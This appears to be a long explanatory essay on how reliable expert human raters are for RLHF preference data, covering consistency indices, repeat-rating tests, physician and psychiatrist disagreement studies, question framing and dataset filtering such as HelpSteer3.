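When there are no known correct answers to check against, psychologists have looked for signs of skill in the judgements themselves. Consistency is an obvious candidate because inconsistency reduces accuracy. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using the results of a personality test. The researcher fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, then tested both on new cases. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they were fitted to, presumably because they applied the same rules more consistently.

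A reward model is trained to predict its raters' judgements, so it may average out some of their random errors, but not their consistent mistakes.

Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a rater who gives every answer 5 out of 10 is perfectly consistent. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), David Weiss and Shanteau therefore proposed a ratio that also rewards telling things apart. They named it the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index:

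CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance of a rater's average marks across items, multiplied by the number of times the rater marked each item. Inconsistency is the average variance among the rater's repeated marks for the same item. In the example below, three raters each mark three answers out of 10 on two occasions. Answer A is in fact the best and C the worst.

| Rater | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
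|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9, 7 | 6, 4 | 3, 1 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Tom | 7, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ines | 3, 1 | 6, 4 | 9, 7 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

Ruth's average marks are 8, 5 and 2, which have a variance of 9, and doubling that gives 18. Each pair of repeated marks differs by 2, which gives a variance of 2, so her ratio is 18/2 = 9. Tom's repeated marks vary just as much, but his average marks barely differ between answers. His ratio is 1, about what random marks would produce.

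Ines has the same ratio as Ruth and gets the order exactly backwards. Perhaps she marks by length, and the worst answer is the longest. The index can't detect this because it uses no information about which answer is right. Larrick and Feiler make the same point with an astrologer, who can reason consistently about the stars without predicting anything correctly.

In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) tested how well the index tracks real skill, using tasks that have right answers. They ranked 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 12 golfers putting towards a target, first by CWS and then by accuracy. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers. Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average matched accuracy better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. That is encouraging for anyone who measures raters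 against a consensus, but the participants could do these tasks reasonably well, and the average of a group with a shared blind spot would be misleading.

Results from aviation are less encouraging. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. Either experience did little to improve this kind of judgement, or the index did not measure what the pilots had learned.

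### Testing an expert rater

The easiest way to test a rater's reliability is to show them some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the two responses in swapped positions. A rater who is right with probability p, independently each time, chooses the same response both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 68% for one who is right 80% of the time.

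The calculation can also be reversed to get an upper limit on accuracy from a rater's repeat rate. A rater who repeats only 68% of their choices can't be more than 80% accurate, assuming they don't remember their earlier answers. A high repeat rate is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since Ines would repeat her choices reliably. The sample also needs to be fairly large. If a rater repeats 41 out of 50 choices, their true repeat rate could plausibly be from 69% to 90%.

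Planted errors test whether a rater can spot the mistakes an expert is hired to catch. A developer copies a sound answer, introduces one serious mistake into the copy, such as a tenfold overdose or a missing notice period, and asks the rater to choose between the two. In some pairs the change should be harmless and the correct verdict a tie, because raters may otherwise learn to look for any difference. If the rater misses a mistake, pointing it out and asking again helps to show whether they overlooked it or thought it unimportant.

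There seems to be little published evidence on how well this test predicts performance on ordinary work. Invented mistakes may be easier to spot than a model's own, which tend to come with plausible reasoning, so mistakes that earlier reviewers found in real model answers are probably better test material. Expertise is uneven within a field, so each kind of mistake needs its own score. For example, a pharmacist who catches every wrong dose may still miss drug interactions.

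Both tests need repeating because raters' standards can shift over months of work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for this reason.

Only cases with known outcomes can expose a mistake that the whole profession makes. To test a rater, the developer picks old cases of this kind, such as a diagnosis that a biopsy later confirmed or a clause that a court later interpreted. The rater sees only what was known at the time and chooses between two answers, one of which turned out to be right. The test needs many cases because sound advice sometimes ends badly. Famous cases are unsuitable because the rater may remember how they ended.

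A rater's own past cases are also risky test material, because a professional's judgement can affect the outcome. A lawyer whose client settles on her advice never finds out what the court would have decided. The typhoid doctor would have scored very well on his own ward because he was infecting the patients he examined.

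## Why do experts disagree with one another?

Two experts can do well on tests like these and still prefer different answers. They may lack a fact that would settle the matter, read the criterion differently or hold different views of good practice. One of them may also have made a mistake. A developer who treats every disagreement as random noise will pay for extra labels, which help with mistakes but can't supply a missing fact. The evidence below comes from four 2026 studies in medicine, in which several doctors judged the same material.

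### Splits among HealthBench's physicians

For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, physicians read conversations and judged whether a model's response met a criterion, such as sending the user to emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements from 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each being one response checked against one of 34 criteria. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

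HealthBench's makers had suggested many reasons for such splits, including vague criteria, ambiguous conversations and differences in specialty or tolerance of risk. They hadn't measured how much each one mattered. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to do so by dividing the variance of the labels into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
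| Residual (everything else) | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in physicians' leniency, known as level noise, account for a tiny share of the disagreement. Dropping the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points. A developer with a similar panel would gain almost nothing by replacing the harshest physicians.

The criterion's share of the variance reflects how often responses meet each criterion, not how much physicians disagree about it. In an analysis of whether physicians disagreed, rather than whether the response passed, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance.

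### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% residual to pattern noise and occasion noise, and conclude that most disagreement depends on the particular case. But their statistical model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences in quality between responses.

In an extreme case, two physicians could judge 100 responses on one criterion and agree every time, passing 77 and failing 23. The model would still put all of the variance in the residual, because neither the physician nor the criterion explains why some responses passed and others failed.

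The split rate gives a better estimate. Two labels of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.5, and two matching labels have a variance of 0. If every case had two graders, the average variance within a case would be 0.225 × 0.5, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up roughly 62% of it. The other 38% comes from differences between cases that the physicians agree on. The criterion accounts for about 16 points of that, which leaves some 22 points of agreed differences inside the residual. So about a quarter of the residual isn't disagreement. (The assumption of two graders holds for 94% of cases.)

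Even 62% is a lot of disagreement, corresponding to a kappa of about 0.36. Differences in physicians' leniency explain only about 4% of it, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from how particular physicians judged particular cases, as Borgohain and Mariathas say. The total is still lower than their headline figure suggests.

No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of this disagreement comes from stable differences of opinion and how much from individual physicians' inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this estimate on a study of breast biopsies, a very different task from judging chatbot answers. When pathologists in that study looked again at a slide they had diagnosed as atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), they repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

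Having physicians judge the same cases twice would show, with little extra work, how much of their disagreement comes from inconsistency. That share is the rate at which they contradict themselves divided by the rate at which they contradict each other. If they reversed their own verdict in 9% of cases and disagreed with a colleague in 22.5%, inconsistency would account for 40% of the disagreement.

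### Borderline answers and missing facts

Physicians disagree most often about responses of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of positive verdicts. Physicians disagreed in 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, and in 38.5% of cases where it was below half. In a curve fitted to the data, disagreement peaks in the middle and falls at both ends, which suggests that physicians also agree about clearly bad responses. The evidence for agreement about bad responses is weaker, because the lowest quality group had a high rate of disagreement.

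The measure is also partly circular, because a split verdict pulls the quality score towards the middle. The pattern remained when a case's own labels were left out of its quality score, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in splits.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

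| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty multiplied them by 1.01, practically no change, although the 95% confidence interval (0.82 to 1.25) does not rule out a small effect.

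Doctors disagree with one another no more when medical knowledge is uncertain than when it is settled. They can all know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed and agree that a good response should say so. But if the user hasn't mentioned their age or their other medicines, each doctor has to guess, and different guesses call for different advice.

The tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in splits, and Borgohain and Mariathas infer that better prompts would leave most disagreement in place. They are right, but the possible gain is larger than one would guess from the 3.4%. If the cases with missing context had split as rarely as those with no uncertainty, the split rate across all the tagged cases would have fallen by nearly a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%. This assumes that the missing context caused the whole difference. The comparison didn't hold the criteria constant, so some of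 the difference may come from what the physicians had to judge in those conversations.

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagree less when judging cases in their own specialty, but their test was weak. They didn't have the physicians' actual specialties, so they inferred each one from the kind of case the physician judged most often, which on average made up only 42% of that physician's cases. Many of these guesses were probably wrong, which would hide a real effect.

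Disagreement between experts is also a poor measure of what a specialist adds, because a cardiologist who catches a mistake that a family doctor misses will disagree with that doctor.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The strongest evidence that experts disagree over values comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models. The researchers wrote the users' messages, which described problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked alone, rating each response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities.

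Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on all eight qualities. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and a common guideline counts anything below 0.40 as poor. The table gives each psychiatrist's average mark for five of the qualities.

| Quality | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
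| Severity of potential harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the three marks for each response lay from their mean. Marks of 4, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.44, and marks of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The mean deviation was 0.60 for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. They describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects. The six most disputed responses all concerned suicide or self-harm, but responses about hallucinations had a slightly higher mean deviation than either subject. With only 36 responses per subject, the gap between suicide and ADHD could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.26.

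In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of good care. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. B worried about safe but cold responses that would discourage people from seeking help. C paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and wanted the model to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional.

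Jafari and colleagues conclude that more practice or discussion wouldn't resolve these differences, because to agree, one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. An average of the psychiatrists' marks would represent none of their views. If Jafari and colleagues are right, a reward model trained on such averages would learn a standard of care that no psychiatrist holds.

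### How far the psychiatrists' disagreement reaches

The paper's main example of experts disagreeing over values is their scores for boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, usually because the response didn't remind the user that it came from an AI. Expert A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

Some of this disagreement may come from the wording of the scale. A score of 2 meant the response had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A response that doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI, makes no diagnosis and recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description. The psychiatrists had to decide which part of the criterion mattered most, and they made different choices.

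Two separate questions would have shown where the psychiatrists disagreed. Anyone can check whether a response says it comes from an AI, and psychiatrists might well agree on whether it recommends professional care when it should. They would then disagree only about whether the reminder should be compulsory. That is a real difference in values, but a developer can settle it once, as a policy, instead of asking psychiatrists to decide it for every response.

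C's high harm scores mean that C rated the responses safer than the other two experts did, because a 5 on the scale means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues read the scores the opposite way, as a sign that C saw more danger. C seems to have found the responses harmless but inadequate, which is a coherent view.

The interviews can't show that philosophy caused the ratings. Only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of that person's temperament or strictness. People are also good at finding principled reasons for what they have already done. A better test would be to ask new psychiatrists about their approach before they rate anything, then check whether it predicts their ratings.

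Some of the disagreement may have come from missing information. The psychiatrists saw a single message and a single response, with no history, and could not ask questions. B said that raters had to imagine the person receiving the response, and might each imagine someone different. A response that suits an adult with a supportive family may be wrong for an isolated teenager, so two psychiatrists with identical values could rate it differently.

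The ICCs are also low partly because most of the responses were fairly good, so their quality varied little. If the responses had been twice as spread out in quality and the psychiatrists just as inconsistent, the ICC for correctness would have been about 0.51 instead of 0.20. A developer whose preference pairs are just as close in quality can still expect low agreement.

Preference pairs would at least remove the differences in strictness, which the ICC in this study counts as disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure of agreement, was negative for boundaries (−0.20), and Jafari and colleagues say that when one rater gave a high score, the others gave low ones. But a constant gap in strictness can also make alpha negative, and the ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, which suggests that the three psychiatrists had a weak tendency to rank responses in the same order.

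The study shows that three well-qualified psychiatrists can follow the same instructions and produce marks that are nearly useless as a common standard. It gives good reason to suspect that values play a part, but it can't show how large a part, or how often other psychiatrists would disagree in the same way.

### Ten physicians with a reference answer

Doctors agree much more on a narrower task. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge five models' answers to each of 200 questions. The physicians could call an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.61. They didn't practice together or discuss their verdicts, so joint training can't explain why they agreed more than the psychiatrists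 did.

The task probably explains why the physicians agreed. The questions came from flashcards for medical students, and each had one gap to fill with a word or short phrase. The physicians could also see the reference answer. Many of the wrong answers may have been easy to reject, since the models' accuracy ranged from 18% to 66%.

The agreement figures also leave out abstentions, which makes the panel look more unanimous than it would have if physicians had been forced to choose. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, so the figures exclude some of the judgements most likely to cause disagreement. Leaving them out is reasonable, because a guess from someone who knows they lack the expertise is worth little.

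The same physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. They agreed poorly on difficulty, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, compared with 0.60 for correctness. This contrast is more informative than the one with the psychiatrists because the people and questions are the same. The physicians had a reference answer to help them judge correctness, but nothing comparable for difficulty. A question that a neurologist finds easy may be hard for a paediatrician, and the panel included both.

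A kappa of 0.61 is therefore a poor predictor of agreement in most preference labelling. Two long treatment plans may both be broadly correct, have no reference answer and differ mainly in what they emphasise. Even the same ten physicians could agree much less when comparing plans like these.

### The same open question, different thresholds

Missing facts and differing values can also combine to cause disagreement. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 20 emergency physicians how urgently people needed care, on a scale from staying at home to going to an emergency department now. Five physicians judged each of 667 cases. Agreement (alpha) was 0.55 overall, but in 217 cases they disagreed substantially.

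Another emergency physician then reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases. For each one, the reviewer gave a verdict and read GPT-5.4's explanation of what caused the disagreement, without knowing that a model had written it. The reviewer's verdict matched the model's in only 10 cases, but the reviewer rated the model's explanation at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy in all 20.

One case concerned a person with unequal pupils after a blow to the head. The key question, according to both the reviewer and the model's output, was whether the pupils had been unequal before the injury. The reviewer would have sent the person to the emergency department, but the model's advice would have been to stay at home.

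This was one physician compared with one model, so it is weak evidence about how two doctors disagree. It does suggest a plausible pattern, in which people see the same gap in the facts but differ in how much risk they will accept. A simple formula shows how this could happen. A doctor should send the patient to hospital if:

chance of a serious injury > 1 ÷ (1 + R)

R is how many times worse it is to miss a serious injury than to cause a needless visit. A doctor who puts R at 99 will recommend a visit when the chance of serious injury is above 1%, while one who puts it at 19 will do so only when the chance is above 5%. If both think the chance is 3%, they will give opposite advice.

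Now suppose an old photograph shows that the patient's pupils have always been unequal, and the chance falls to 0.2%. Both doctors will recommend staying at home. If the photograph shows that the difference is new and the chance rises to 20%, both will recommend hospital. The doctors' values haven't changed, but at either of these probabilities they lead to the same recommendation.

This may help explain why missing context increased the split rate on HealthBench. It may also explain some of the disagreement about suicide, where missing an emergency is especially serious and a single message reveals little about the person's risk.

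### Four causes and their remedies

Developers can more easily tell the causes of disagreement apart if they ask experts for their reasons and then change one thing at a time. The table shows this approach for two lawyers who disagree about which of two draft indemnity clauses is better.

| Cause | What happened | What would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | One lawyer assumed that the client was the buyer, the other the seller | They agree once they know who the client is | Supply the fact or state an assumption |
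| Unclear criterion | One judged legal protection, the other ease of reading | They agree when they judge each quality separately | Split or define the criterion |
| Error | One overlooked a cap on liability | That lawyer changes the verdict after seeing the cap | Correct the label and add checks |
| Differing professional values | One would accept more risk to close the deal | They still disagree after all of the above | Set a policy or keep both views |

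When experts disagree, the developer should first check whether the prompt is missing information, because adding a fact is often easy. Completing the prompt isn't always right, though, because real users leave things out, and a model trained only on complete prompts won't learn to ask for missing details. If the missing fact would change the advice, one of the responses that the expert compares should be a request for it. Otherwise, the developer should tell every rater to make the same assumption.

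If a criterion is unclear, it helps to ask narrower questions and give examples, especially of responses that satisfy one part of the criterion but fail another. On HealthBench, physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria that called for a value judgement. This factor and two measures of length together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement, so Borgohain and Mariathas expect better wording alone to help little. However, they studied HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians had already validated, and a developer's first draft may well have more room for improvement.

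When a disagreement stems from an error, the experts should re-examine the case and cite evidence. They should record their verdicts before they see anyone else's, because Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions can produce conformity instead of independent judgement. A rater who then changes a verdict should point to the fact or passage that justifies the change, such as a cap they had overlooked, rather than defer to a colleague's longer experience.

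A third vote is a weaker remedy for error. In a larger part of the German study, with two physicians per question, 2,770 of 18,000 answers had no majority verdict at first. An extra physician's vote settled 92% of them, but a third vote breaks a tie whether or not the winning side is right.

If experts still disagree when they have the same facts, understand the question in the same way and have checked their work, they differ in their values. Some of these disagreements are about policy choices that the developer should make openly, such as whether a model must always remind users that it is an AI. For the rest, recording who preferred what, and why, is better than averaging the views.

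None of the four studies sorted its disagreements by cause, so they don't show what share each cause accounts for. A developer could estimate the shares in its own data by taking 50 pairs on which experts disagreed and going through the four checks with those experts. A sample of that size would give only rough proportions, but it would show whether most of the disagreements came from the prompts or from the experts.

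## How do the question and the screen change the judgement?

Many psychologists think people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks, using whatever the question brings to mind. A lawyer might then choose a different clause because the developer reworded the question, swapped the two drafts or removed the tie button, even though her view of the law hadn't changed. If so, a developer who goes back over a disagreement with two experts may be wrong to assume that each already had a verdict and the question only recorded it.

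### Preferences built on the spot

Drawing on sixty years of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many answers in RLHF data are not preferences. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, and he called these answers non-attitudes. Later experiments found that people would choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or change their choice when "90% survival rate" was reworded as "10% mortality rate".

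The earlier model of a reader's verdict as a weighted sum shows how this can happen to a careful expert. Suppose one hospital discharge letter, A, deserves 9 for clarity and 6 for completeness, while another, B, deserves 6 and 8. If a doctor is asked which letter a patient would rather receive, she may put 60% of the weight on clarity and the rest on completeness, which gives A 7.8 and B 6.8. If she is asked which she would rather find in the file, she may put only 30% on clarity, and B wins by 7.4 to 6.9. Both answers are sincere. If the question is only "Which is better?", she has to choose the weights, and her choice may change from day to day.

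Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a rater gives the same verdict when the same item returns later, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, when the order changes, and when a different item raises the same issue. Repeating 5% of a batch adds about 5% to its cost. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify only the least consistent raters. These checks, like any test of consistency, miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

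Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first check on PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages are shares of the 44 inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The classification also depends partly on the topic, since inconsistent ratings of a greeting count as a non-attitude more or less by definition.

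The wording check used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 paid participants from the general public rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. One researcher judged that three pairs of these requests had the same meaning. Participants rated the two requests in a pair more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, a participant gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

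The reactor example may reflect knowledge more than preference. The second request was phrased in terms of maximising power output, and a person who knows nothing about reactors could easily take it for an engineering question. A nuclear engineer would probably see the same danger in both. If so, wording should affect experts less on matters of fact, but still affect them when they weigh one virtue against another. The study included no experts, so it did not test this.

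### Do inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. The result concerns value judgements by general raters, and it needs some care even on those terms. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater:

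inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

They then split the raters at the median level of consistency. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency was not just random error around a shared view.

The ratio, though, measures how much a rater's scores vary across different requests on one theme, not across repeated ratings of the same request. Li and colleagues had written requests that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous. A rater who gives three questions about self-harm scores of 15, 50 and 95 may be distinguishing a worried parent from someone in danger, but a rater who gives all three a 95 will look more consistent. The ratio can therefore penalise raters for discriminating between requests, which the CWS index treated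 as a sign of skill.

The percentage is also uncertain. An appendix compares simulated five-rater panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from only the consistent or the inconsistent half. Panels from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The 28 flips together equal 18.7% of 150, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed about one verdict in nine.

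Both figures would probably be lower on ordinary data. Li and colleagues chose borderline requests, aiming to draw 64% from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a small shift in scores can flip a majority. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect stable preferences, and they leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. In professional work, their argument applies best to close calls.

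### Teaching people how to prefer

If the question helps to form the preference, a developer could try to shape that preference on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). Participants learned to steer a van across a grid, then watched pairs of short drives and chose the one they preferred in each pair. In the paper's simplest example, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50.

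There are at least two sensible ways to judge a drive. One is its partial return, meaning the points it earned. The other is its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best possible play:

regret = best total possible from the start − (points earned + best total still possible from where the drive stops)

Suppose the van starts six squares from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Drive A moves three squares away from the goal and picks up one coin on the last of them, which earns −3 + 1 = −2. The goal is now nine squares away, so the van can still earn at most 50 − 9 = 41. The regret is 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5. Drive B moves three squares towards the goal and earns −3. The van can still earn at most 47, so the regret is zero.

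A rater who goes by partial return prefers A by one point and, under the Bradley–Terry formula, picks it 73% of the time. A rater who goes by regret prefers B by five points and picks it 99% of the time. If the developer wrongly assumes that the second rater goes by partial return, the algorithm might infer from the choice of B, the drive with fewer points, that the rater dislikes coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one of two rules, partial return or regret. First, they displayed each drive's partial return or regret on the screen, which is possible only when the developer already knows the right scores. Second, they trained people to calculate one of the two, with practice and feedback. Third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table gives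 the share of choices that matched the intended rule.

| Method | Intended rule | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the figures | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
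| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the figures worked in the original game, and so did training. But the trained groups also got a reworded question, such as which path had the "highest score so far", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

Training participants to judge by partial return carried over well when they moved to a new game with a spaceship and different points, but training them to judge by regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect mental fatigue, because regret takes more effort to work out. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, but its average was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult". People also tended to judge by regret without any training, which left less room for improvement.

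Rewording the question moved people towards partial return, which they didn't naturally use, but had no clear effect when it was meant to move them towards regret, which they already used. In a version of the game with random tunnels, neither of two reworded questions significantly shifted people towards its intended rule, and one significantly shifted them towards the other rule.

The groups were small, with 39 to 43 people per group for the displayed figures and only nine or ten for the other methods. Each person in the smaller groups judged about 50 pairs. The statistical tests treated those choices as independent, but one person's habits can affect all 50, so the p-values are too low.

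Getting people to follow a rule didn't always improve the result, either. After training in partial return, people's choices in the original game fitted that rule much better, but the reward learned from those choices led to worse driving than the control group's did. People who learned partial return followed it in three choices out of four, even though they rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. A developer could likewise get a panel of lawyers to give matching judgements by training them in a rule that half of them think is wrong.

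### From driving to text

Most RLHF for language models asks about a single answer, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the two rules, judging by results and judging by method, then coincide. They can differ when a model works through many steps. Suppose one run of a legal research task searches the wrong jurisdiction but finds a useful case by luck, while another searches the right databases in a sensible order but stops before it finds anything. If the question is only "Which run is better?", a lawyer who judges by results will prefer the first and one who judges by method will prefer the second, because the question doesn't specify which rule to use.

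A developer collecting preferences on text should find out which question raters answer by default. The developer can easily test this by showing all the experts the same pairs of answers, then asking half of them "Which answer is better?" and the other half "Which answer would you send to this client?" If the verdicts hardly differ, the wording matters little. If they differ a lot, the developer has to decide which verdict the model should learn from.

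The training results favour simple rules and practice on material close to the real task. A tax lawyer who has practised on short questions about deductions may not apply the same standard to a forty-page opinion on a merger. The lawyer example extrapolates from people who watched vans and knew exactly what every coin was worth. No one can give a lawyer the correct number of points for a well-drafted warranty.

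### Specialist raters in HelpSteer3-Preference

One of the best-documented sources of evidence from text is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset that Nvidia released in March 2025. It contains 40,476 preference pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

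| Subset | Pairs | Requirement for annotators | Vendor | Source of prompts | Weighted kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist requirement | Scale AI | WildChat | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Relevant degree | Scale AI | WildChat | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Software engineering experience | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated | ShareGPT | 0.857 |

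WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots. The specialists did not judge professional advice, because the guidelines required annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

The very high agreement figures describe only the data left after filtering. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the rest. They then dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points. If five annotators choose −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the filter keeps 1, 2 and 2 and removes the ratings of the two annotators who preferred the first response.

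With five annotators, the second rule can never remove a pair, because at least three of the five will always favour the same response and verdicts on the same side differ by at most 2 points. A rough calculation suggests that five people picking numbers at random would get a weighted kappa above 0.8 after this filter. A figure of 0.89 therefore shows very little about how well the annotators agreed, and the near-identical figures for general and specialist raters can't show whether expertise made a difference.

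The annotators were not guessing. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports an unfiltered figure of 0.489 for the previous dataset. The same kind of filter raised it to 0.843, and leaving out pairs with an average verdict near zero raised it to 0.878. Reward models trained on the 2025 data also scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two public tests, so the labels carry useful information.

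But the filter is risky for expert work, because it would discard the verdict of a lone pharmacist who noticed a dangerous drug interaction. When one expert's verdict is an outlier, it would be better to send the pair back with that expert's reason attached.

### Order and ties

Survey researchers have long known that people sometimes favour the first or last item on a list. In their 2023 review, *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues found no study that had measured such effects in RLHF.

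In the 2024 Nvidia data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Excluding tasks with no winner, the second response won 53% of the time, a lead of about 0.13 points under the Bradley–Terry model. Even this small lead may not come from the order, because Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second responses also got higher helpfulness scores, but raters gave those scores while looking at the same two responses, so the order may have affected them too.

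A developer can show each order to half the raters, so that any order effect cancels out on average, though this adds a little noise. The order of the tasks should also vary between raters. If every expert sees the hardest contracts last, they will all be tired when they judge the pairs that most need a fresh mind.

Whether to allow ties is harder to decide. Wang and colleagues left out a tie button to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. They had some justification, because annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score. A tie button could have hidden those preferences.

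A forced choice also records preferences that raters don't have. If three raters see no difference and each picks "slightly better" at random, all three will agree a quarter of the time, and their agreement will look like a real but mild preference. In the 2025 guidelines, Wang and colleagues told annotators to lean towards the shorter response when two responses seemed tied. Raters who follow this instruction will agree on every tie. The reward model will then learn from each one that shorter is better, which is Nvidia's policy, perhaps a reasonable one, rather than the annotators' judgement.

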